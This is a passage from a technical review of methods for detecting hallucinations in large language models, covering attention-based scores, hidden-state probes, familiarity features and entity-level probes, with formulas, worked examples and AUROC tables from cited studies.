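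Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, got much lower figures. They ran ReDeEP separately on two of RAGTruth's three tasks, and with Llama 2 7B it scored 0.54 and 0.52. Pooling the tasks may explain part of the gap. If one task produces more hallucinations than another, a score that is simply higher on that task will beat 0.5 on the combined set. Differences in tuning may also contribute.

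### Attention as a graph

Bazarova and colleagues propose TOHA, a detector that treats the prompt and answer tokens as points in a graph. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, and distances within the prompt count as zero. TOHA finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. The score is that total length divided by the number of answer tokens.

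Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first attends to a prompt token with a weight of 0.8, so the distance between them is 0.2. The second attends to the first answer token with a weight of 0.6 and to any prompt token with a weight of at most 0.3, so its shortest link is to the first answer token, at a distance of 0.4. The score is the average of these distances, (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. Unlike the lookback ratio, this score does not penalise a token for attending to earlier answer tokens, as long as those tokens connect closely to the prompt.

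TOHA averages the score over at most ten heads, which it picks using 50 to 100 labelled answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B. SelfCheckGPT used only one further answer for comparison here, instead of the ten in the earlier tests.

| Test | TOHA | Highest token entropy | SelfCheckGPT | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers from web passages | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth, news summaries | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
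| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

TOHA did very well on the two question sets with short answers. On RAGTruth it did no better than the highest token entropy, which needs neither attention weights nor labels. With Mistral 7B, TOHA scored 0.76 on the web passages and entropy scored 0.68, but the two tied on the news summaries.

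Many of the heads that TOHA selects are copying heads, which researchers can identify without labelled hallucinations. For Llama 2 7B, averaging the four strongest copying heads gave 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on the web passages, nearly as good as the version that uses labels. Related methods in the *Large Language Models Hallucination* survey include LapEigvals, which computes spectral features of the attention graph, and HalluZig, which tracks how the graph changes from layer to layer.

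### Signals that need no source document

Attention can also help reveal factual errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, RAUQ, measures how strongly each answer token attends to the token just before it. In one example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. It wrote "falcon" instead of gloves and a dagger. At "falcon", one head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply.

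In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token, so it needs no labels. It then combines this head's weight aᵢ with the token's probability pᵢ:

confidenceᵢ = α × pᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × confidenceᵢ₋₁

For pretrained models, α is 0.2. Suppose the previous token had a confidence of 0.9 and the next has a probability of 0.8. The next token's confidence is then 0.66 if the attention weight is 0.7, but only 0.30 if the weight is 0.2. Low confidence in one token also lowers the confidence of later tokens, which may build on the error. The layer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of these confidences, and RAUQ takes the highest uncertainty among the middle layers.

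Across four pretrained models with 7 to 10 billion parameters and twelve data sets of questions, summaries and translations, RAUQ had the best average AUROC of the methods compared, but its 0.716 was only slightly above perplexity's 0.710. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in prediction rejection ratio was clearer, at 0.41 against 0.37. Most of the signal seems to come from the token probabilities, since a score that used only the selected heads' attention reached 0.14. For post-trained models, RAUQ replaces the probability with a score based on entropy and sets α to 0.9, so the attention term has a weight of only 0.1. The errors RAUQ missed were mostly common misconceptions, which fits the earlier evidence that learned falsehoods come with little uncertainty.

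van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how concentrated each head's attention is. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal attention to all T available tokens:

divergence = ln T − H, where H is the entropy of the attention weights in natural logarithms

With four tokens, equal weights give 0, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45, and all the weight on one token gives 1.39. A logistic regression combines the heads' averages over the answer, so this method, unlike RAUQ, needs labelled answers.

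On three post-trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the method's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), and 0.77 to 0.95 on grade-school mathematics. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 0.835, about the same as LapEigvals (0.836) and slightly below a probe on hidden states (0.850). It scored higher than both on TruthfulQA (0.91 against 0.83 and 0.82), but that comparison used only 216 examples. Its lead over TOHA on HotpotQA (0.78 against 0.71) is doubtful because van Dijk copied the TOHA figure from a test on a different version of Mistral 7B.

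Extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers, although one might expect an unsure model to spread its attention widely. Part of the signal appears before the model writes anything. In one test on TriviaQA, attention within the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer. The detector may therefore be responding partly to how hard the question is.

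### Tracing an answer back through its reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, its overall probability for the answer is a sum over all possible chains of reasoning, and there are far too many to add up. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, use attention to reduce the sum to a few tokens. Their method, UQAC, works as follows:

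1. Starting from the answer, it finds up to three reasoning tokens with the most attention, using the 16 heads whose attention is most concentrated. It reduces the weights on the nearest tokens, which usually get high attention whatever they mean.
2. It repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning.
3. It keeps at most ten of the tokens it found, choosing those whose output logits are most similar to the answer's.
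4. It replaces one of these tokens at a time with each alternative that had a probability above 0.01, and adds up the joint probabilities of the answer and the tokens. On average this takes seven combinations.

Li and colleagues tested UQAC on nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC first, then expected calibration error.

| Score | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | MATH (harder maths) | BBH (mixed reasoning) |
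|---|---|---|---|
| UQAC | 0.61, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.26 | 0.67, 0.24 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.79, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.45 |

UQAC was better calibrated than the probability of the whole response on every test, but it ranked answers worse on both mathematics tests. Wrong answers on those two tests tended to be longer, which lowers the probability of the whole response and makes errors easier to detect from it. UQAC's calibration advantage is also less useful than it looks, because Li and colleagues balanced the tests so that half the answers were right, and a constant confidence of 50% would have had a calibration error of zero. Attention also contributed little to the ranking. When they skipped the attention tracing and chose tokens by similarity alone, UQAC's AUROC on three small models fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

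### Does attention show what caused the error?

An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a token, not how much that token affects the output. The head multiplies the weight by a vector computed from the token's hidden state, so even a large weight changes little if that vector contains little useful information. Later layers can also cancel what the head adds. Beyond the first layer, the hidden state at "Australia" already contains information from earlier tokens, so attention to that position doesn't necessarily mean that the model used the word itself.

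Bazarova and colleagues describe attention that carries no useful content. Copying heads tend to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy, and hallucinated answers often show this pattern. It might also explain why van Dijk found extremely concentrated attention in wrong answers. UQAC sets the weight on the first token to zero for a similar reason.

Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence for the objection. They took hallucinated answers from Llama 2 7B and asked GPT-4o whether the passage that received the most attention showed that the answer conflicted with the source. It did in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the relevant passage but failed to use it. This is a problem for any detector that only measures where attention goes. ReDeEP partly avoids this problem by checking whether the attended content resembles the hidden state that produces the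 output.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and did the same to nearby heads in the same layers for comparison. Disrupting the copying heads made the model assign much lower probabilities to truthful responses than disrupting the others did. A tenfold increase in the output of the feed-forward networks most associated with hallucination also had a larger effect than the same increase in neighbouring networks. These experiments show that the components matter for producing faithful text, but not that a low source score on a particular sentence identifies the cause of its error.

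Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in RAUQ with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of a layer contributes to the output. The average prediction rejection ratio barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.440, so RAUQ does not depend on attention weights being a faithful explanation. But this result only weakly supports a causal reading of attention, because RAUQ gets much of its signal from token probabilities.

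van Dijk claims only that attention divergence predicts errors, not that it causes them. Prediction is enough for a detector, but a developer cannot assume that the same heads will be informative in another model: the classifier selected no head that was common to all three models.

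## What can a probe trained on hidden states detect?

A hidden state can hold evidence of an error that doesn't show up in the token probabilities or the attention weights. It consists of thousands of numbers, none of which indicates an error by itself, so a probe learns from labelled examples which combination of them goes with errors. On questions similar to its training examples, a probe is usually better than token probabilities at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. It is less clear whether the probe detects falsehood itself or something that often accompanies it, such as an unfamiliar subject or a hard question.

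### How to train a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten data sets. Their procedure is typical:

1. **Collect questions with known answers.** They used 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing from each data set, or fewer if the set was small.
2. **Generate answers.** These should come from the model that the probe will later monitor, because a probe trained on one model may not work on another.
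3. **Label the answers.** For most data sets, an answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. A manual check found this rule accurate in almost all cases.
4. **Store the hidden states.** At two bytes per number, one vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. Storing every layer for 96 tokens of a 32-layer model takes about 25 megabytes per answer.
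5. **Choose a layer and a token.** Train a probe for each candidate and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a group of questions reserved for this choice.
6. **Fit the final probe.**
7. **Test it on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.** Choosing the layer on the test questions would make the result look better than it is.

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression:

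P(error) = σ(w₁h₁ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.8 and b = 0.3, the sum would be −1.4, so the probability of an error would be 0.20.

Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the true label. In the example, this loss is 0.22 if the answer was right and 1.62 if it was wrong. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, which it could otherwise easily do with 4,096 weights and a few thousand examples.

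### Statements that the model reads

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an early probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to rank the options in multiple-choice questions.

Azaria and Mitchell expected hidden states to encode whether a statement is true, since its truth affects what text is likely to follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, the text may well describe a misconception from the past. A model can still write a falsehood that its later hidden states encode as false, because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. GPT-4 wrongly completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system".

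The dataset for the probe had 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For most topics, the true sentences came from tables, and the false ones were made by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The model read each sentence, and the probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, classified the hidden state of the last token. The probe was always tested on a topic left out of its training.

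With Llama 2 7B, the probe averaged 83% accuracy, from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, it averaged 71%. Asking OPT directly whether a sentence was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. The probe's averages are slightly optimistic because they use the best of five layers.

The probe was less accurate on sentences that the model wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 sentences that made factual claims, and checked them through web searches. The probe's accuracy was at most 64%, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76 depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although only 49% were. A stricter threshold, set on some of the new sentences, raised the best accuracy to 71%. Layer 28 was best with this threshold, whereas layer 20 had been best on the prepared sentences. Azaria and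 Mitchell could not explain the change. GPT-4, given only the text, classified 84% correctly.

### The signal is strongest at the answer itself

SAPLMA reads the last token of a sentence, but the model may have given its answer well before that. If it writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city in the south-east", only "Canberra" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct.

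The table compares probes trained at different positions with a score that needs no probe, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. It lists AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct first, then Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Detector | TriviaQA (trivia) | WinoBias (resolving pronouns) | Math (word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.74, 0.82 |
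| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.53, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.89 |

The probe at the exact answer did best in every column, although it beat the probe at the last token by only 0.02 for Llama on trivia. Within a response, the signal was strong just after the question, weakened, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again slightly near the end.

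The probe's advantage over token probabilities depends on the model. On the pretrained Mistral 7B, detection using the lowest token probability in the exact answer scored 0.85 on TriviaQA, about the same as the probe's 0.84. This fits the evidence that pretrained models' probabilities are well calibrated. The probe was still much better on WinoBias (0.89 against 0.58) and somewhat better on the maths problems (0.96 against 0.84).

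Finding the exact answer within a response takes an extra step. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral 7B Instruct to copy the short answer out of the long one, and dropped questions where this failed. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models extracted the answer from 95% to 99% of its own responses. All ten data sets contain tasks with one clear answer, so the method does not directly apply to an essay with dozens of claims. The probes also transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills.

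### Predicting an error from the question alone

A probe can also run before the model writes anything. By the end of the question, the hidden states already reflect the subject and possibly facts about it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on the question's last hidden state to predict whether a model could answer.

A probe that reads only the question cannot distinguish between two answers to it. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples, the best such probe would give every answer an error probability of 0.4, whether the answer was right or wrong.

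HALT, a detector by Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), can use either the question alone or the question and the answer. (They later renamed the paper *DRIFT*, a name it shares with an unrelated method.) HALT takes the hidden states of every token, not just the last one, at a single layer and passes them to a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters, which estimates the probability that the answer will be right. The training labels come from GPT-4o, which compared one generated answer per question with the reference answer. The table gives AUROC for the question alone, then with the answer included.

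| Test | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.94 | 0.84, 0.89 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| WebQuestions | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional subjects, multiple choice) | 0.71, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.76 |

Including the answer always raised the AUROC, but only by 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the signal on these tests was available before the model began its answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the question alone gave a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. That comparison favours HALT because it was trained on labelled questions from each data set, while semantic entropy needs no labels. Bhatnagar and colleagues also report results from the best layer for each combination, which probably inflates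 the figures a little.

On WebQuestions, the best layer was around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2, 20 of 28 in Qwen and 28 of 35 in Gemma. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because predicting the next token does not require it. They did not test this explanation directly, but SAPLMA also worked best at a middle layer of Llama 2.

A detector can combine signals from several layers. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trained a separate logistic regression on each layer of three models that answer questions about images, then combined the most useful regressions. The combination had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 across two tests, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for SAPLMA. The largest gain, from 0.62 to 0.76, was on a test set of only about 170 questions.

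### Training on how often the model fails

HALT is trained on one answer per question, but a model that samples its answers may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 is spread thinly over many wrong ones. Greedy decoding would normally produce the right answer, so the training label would be "right", even though 70% of sampled answers would be wrong.

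*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) replaces this label with the share of wrong answers among ten samples. The paper proves that this share has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the error rate. It is still a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points when the true error rate is 70%.

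Their probe also learns which words of the question to read. It has its own query vector q and weights the hidden states h₁ to hₙ of the prompt's tokens as follows:

weight of token j = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hₖ), summed over all the prompt's tokens

The probe then applies logistic regression to the weighted average of the hidden states. The weights in this average belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own attention weights.

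Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five post-trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the AUROC for probes of this design, averaged over the five models.

| Test | Question, one-answer labels | Question, ten-answer labels | Answer, ten-answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The ten-answer labels helped when the probe read only the question. The size of the benefit on HotpotQA is uncertain because, for two of the five models, the scores with the two kinds of label match to two decimal places, which would be unlikely for separately trained probes. Letting the probe read the answer helped most on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts, so more of the uncertainty may arise while the model works out the answer.

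The scores behind these averages varied widely between models. On SQuAD, the question-only probe scored 0.69 on the smallest Qwen model and 0.86 on Qwen3.5-9B. On Natural Questions, the question-only probe scored higher on Qwen3.5-9B (0.82) than the probe that read the answer (0.77), so the answer probe was probably missing information available elsewhere in the hidden states. Question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.60 on any test, so the better probes must have been using more than length.

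### Getting labels without human annotators

Probes need thousands of labeled answers, and paying people to check that many is expensive. Matching answers against a reference is cheap but fails when the wording differs. Weak supervision instead combines several imperfect automatic checks. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label Llama 2 7B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions whose answers were not in the passage.

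Each answer has two labels. Under the rule-based label, an answer counts as supported if it contains a reference answer word for word, or if a small language model turns the two texts into vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.72. For an unanswerable question, the answer must contain a phrase such as "not enough information". The other label comes from Mistral 7B Instruct, which reads the passage, question and answer and judges whether the passage supports the answer. The probes were trained on Mistral's label, so the rule-based label mainly served to identify doubtful cases.

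Five probes trained on about 10,500 answers had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 on 5,000 new ones. The weakest averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens before classifying each answer. The strongest was a small transformer that first processed the tokens within each layer and then compared the layers.

These scores may largely measure how well the probes reproduce Mistral's judgements. Mistral appears to have labelled the test answers too, and Salehmohamed and colleagues report no human check. If Mistral regularly labels a certain kind of unsupported answer as supported, the probe will learn the same error, and the test will score it as correct. The comparison with simpler methods is also doubtful. Scores based on an answer's similarity to the reference had an AUROC of only 0.41 to 0.42, worse than guessing, possibly because unanswerable questions have no reference to compare with.

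A developer could still train the probe on weak labels and have people check a few hundred test answers. That would show how much of the measured accuracy carries over to real errors, and it would cost much less than labelling everything by hand.

### Is the probe reading question difficulty?

HALT's results suggest that much of a probe's signal reflects how hard the question is. If the signal reflected only difficulty, a probe could not help choose among several answers to the same question.

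For each question, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers and kept the one their probe rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried (trivia, pronouns and maths). The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Choosing the most common answer fails on those questions, so the probe must have detected something about the answers other than how often the model gave them.

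On trivia questions, a probe could learn to detect how famous a name is rather than whether the answer is true, because right answers may tend to be better-known names than wrong ones.

### Is it reading familiarity?

Models do have internal features that respond to whether a subject is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, using only a few at a time:

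h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, where most of the a values are zero

Each direction d is a feature, and its a value measures how active it is. Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They left out the other subjects. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than the other. A feature active on 80% of unknown subjects and 5% of known ones would score 0.75.

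The best features worked across all four kinds of subject. One responds to "Michael Jordan", and another responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to invented titles such as "20 Angry Men". In Gemma 2 2B, the scores peaked around layer 9 of 26.

These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-subject feature in the post-trained 2B model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. The same change made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. In one example, strengthening the known-subject feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, instead of declining.

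The intervention was large, about twice the usual length of the hidden state vector, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, since a model can guess two facts correctly or fail on the particular facts they chose. More important for detection, a model may recognise a famous player and still get the player's birthplace wrong, and a detector that relied on familiarity would miss that error.

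Familiarity cannot explain everything that probes detect. Azaria and Mitchell give 17 example sentences with their scores, where 1 means true. "The Earth is flat" scored 0.03, although its words must be common in the training text. But "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which is true if "basketeer" means a basketball player, scored only 0.05, and the rare word seems to have lowered its score. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues more generally that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance to training data.

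Negation is a better test because adding "not" reverses whether a sentence is true but leaves most of its words unchanged. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on Mistral 7B worked on negated statements for four topics but barely worked for a fifth. Probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", and accuracy was generally higher on more capable models.

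### Can a probe find truth without labels?

A probe that learns from human labels can pick up anything that happens to go with them. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), avoids labels by using a rule of logic: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method gives the model both versions and trains a probe to minimise:

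(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probe's outputs for the two versions. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, and the second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. If the probe rates both versions as likely, at 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 1.13.

The main objection is that nothing in the formula refers to truth. Any property that holds for exactly one version of each pair, such as being what most people would say, would satisfy it. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 also leaves the loss unchanged, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means true.

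Azaria and Mitchell object that the method needs two versions of every statement and training examples from the same topic, which makes it awkward to run on text as a model writes it. They add that it improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points over asking the model directly, compared with nearly 20 for SAPLMA. But these two figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show that SAPLMA is better.

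### Confident errors remain hard to detect

Probes seem to be worse at detecting errors that a model repeats than at detecting inconsistent answers, which suggests that they don't detect truth itself. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns of error on TriviaQA from the hidden states of a single answer. The probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer. One possible explanation is that the model's hidden states are similar whether it is consistently wrong or consistently right.

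Bhatnagar and colleagues likewise say that HALT detects errors from missing knowledge but cannot detect errors from false training data or faulty reasoning. Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that probes may still catch some persistent errors that other scores miss. But a low probe score is better evidence that the model is confident than that its answer is true.

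## How can errors be located within a long answer?

One uncertainty score can be enough for a short answer that makes a single claim, but a long answer makes many. In a test set used by *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the median long answer from two Llama models contained 13 or 14 names, dates and similar details that another language model had checked on the web. The paper labels a whole answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of those details are unsupported, so an answer with one unsupported detail out of 14 still passes.

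Even a score that perfectly identified which answers contain errors would often be hard to act on, because it wouldn't show the user which details to doubt. Suppose an answer contains 14 details, each right 95% of the time, independently of the others. About half of such answers would contain an error (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51), and rejecting them would discard mostly correct text.

### Tokens, entities and claims

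A detector can score individual tokens, named entities or whole claims. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911", when she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. A token-level detector scores every token in the sentence, an entity-level detector scores "Marie Curie", "Nobel Prize in Physics" and "1911" separately, and a claim-level detector gives the whole statement one score.

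Each token's score is available as soon as the model writes the token, but most tokens in a wrong passage show little sign of error. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) measured how well entropy separates hallucinated tokens from supported ones in RAGTruth answers by four open-weight models. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. Once a model has written the start of an invented name, the rest may follow predictably.

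Grouping tokens into entities helps because one suspicious token is enough to flag the whole name. Much of the signal also seems to come from entities, since van Dijk found that attention divergence was most informative on names and numbers. But the entities in the Curie sentence are all real, and the error is in how the sentence combines them. A claim is the more natural unit there, although the detector then has to extract claims from the text.

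People often disagree about where an error begins and ends. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) analysed a data set in which three people marked hallucinated passages in answers about images. Of the characters that anyone marked, 80% to 86% were marked by only one of the three. No detector can match labels like these closely, whatever unit of text it checks.

### Labelling invented names and dates by web search

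*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed work on entities. The researchers chose entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text and a detector can score them as they appear. They also argue that a false claim usually contains an invented or misused entity.

LongFact++ is a set of about 20,000 prompts designed to collect errors. The prompts cover specialised topics, biographies, research citations and famous court cases, and each includes an instruction to give as many specific details as possible. This produces plenty of hallucinations to learn from, though probably more than ordinary use would.

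Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then read each answer. It copied out the shortest span containing each entity, searched for evidence, and labelled the span "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". To be labelled "supported", an entity had to be real and also correct in its sentence, so the labels can catch some errors like the Curie one. The researchers discarded any span that did not match the original answer, since the labelling model could also hallucinate.

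They counted "insufficient information" as hallucinated. This could teach a probe to flag obscure details that are true but hard to find online.

Labelling one answer cost about $0.70. The main training set included about 22,000 long answers from five models, so it would have cost roughly $15,000. Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in several ways:

- A person who labelled 50 spans independently agreed with Claude on 84% of them.
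- They planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, and Claude found 81% of them.
- In the unchanged parts of those passages, Claude wrongly flagged 16% of the entities it checked.

The last two figures may be optimistic, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to check than most. The same procedure labelled the long answers used for testing, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the labels.

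### Training a probe on spans

The simpler detector is a linear probe, the same kind of logistic regression that other researchers use for whole answers. It takes each token's hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

The difficulty in training is that a labelled span may be longer than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and a probe should not have to give "born" a high score. The loss therefore has two parts:

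loss = (1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ L(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ L(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

Here pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, the labels yᵢ and yₛ are 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The first sum covers all tokens, and the second covers the labelled spans. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for all others, because most tokens lie outside any entity.

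Suppose the four tokens of a hallucinated span score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, their losses in the first sum add up to 7.0, nearly all of it from the three low scores. The span's loss in the second sum is only 0.11, because it depends only on the highest score. If the span were supported, that loss would be 2.30, because the 0.9 would be a false alarm. Training starts with ω at 0, so that the probe learns from every token, and gradually raises it to 1, which shifts the training toward the most informative token.

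The stronger detector also uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. Training these matrices together with the probe changes the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, but it can also change the model's answers.

### How well the entity probes work

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell shows AUROC, then the share of hallucinations caught when the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct items. Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy for long answers by sampling ten continuations from just before each entity and comparing their meanings.

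| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 30% | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64, 24% | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 50% | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.78, 43% | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

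Both probes were much better than the other two scores on long answers, including medical answers, which the probes were not trained on. This was also true for Llama 3.1 8B, where the linear probe reached about 0.85 and the LoRA probe about 0.90 on both long tests. Semantic entropy may be at a disadvantage here because sampled continuations can turn to different subjects even when the model has little uncertainty about the facts.

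The linear probe's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. For the 8B model, token entropy beat it on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy was slightly better on MATH (0.85 against 0.84). The TriviaQA scores also look higher than they would in normal use, because the test kept only questions that a model got right in all five samples or wrong in all five. A detector could therefore do well by recognising which questions were too hard for the model.

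The results on MATH suggest that the probes detect more than invented entities. MATH solutions contain few names or dates, so Obeso and colleagues took the highest token score in each solution and compared it with the correctness of the final answer. This tests whether the probes can detect a wrong solution, but not whether they can locate the faulty step.

With 72% recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, the LoRA probe still misses many errors and flags many correct entities. If an answer contained 100 entities, 10 of them wrong, the probe would catch about seven of the wrong ones, miss about three, and flag nine correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistaken.

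Linear probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia. Asking the model whether a particular sentence contained a hallucination also worked poorly on long answers, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia.

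When a LoRA probe attached to one model read answers written by another, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. The probe must therefore get most of its signal from processing text already written, and may not be detecting doubt that arises as the model writes. Probes on larger models did better, perhaps because those models have learned more facts to compare the text with.

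### Keeping the model's answers unchanged

The LoRA results in the table come from a setting that did little to protect the model's answers. Obeso and colleagues tested LoRA's side effects on Llama 3.1 8B by having GPT-4.1 compare the altered model's answers with the original's, and by measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Detector | AUROC on LongFact | Preferred over original | MMLU accuracy |
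|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 50% (same answers) | 70.9% |
| LoRA probe, main setting | 0.89 | 34% | 67.4% |
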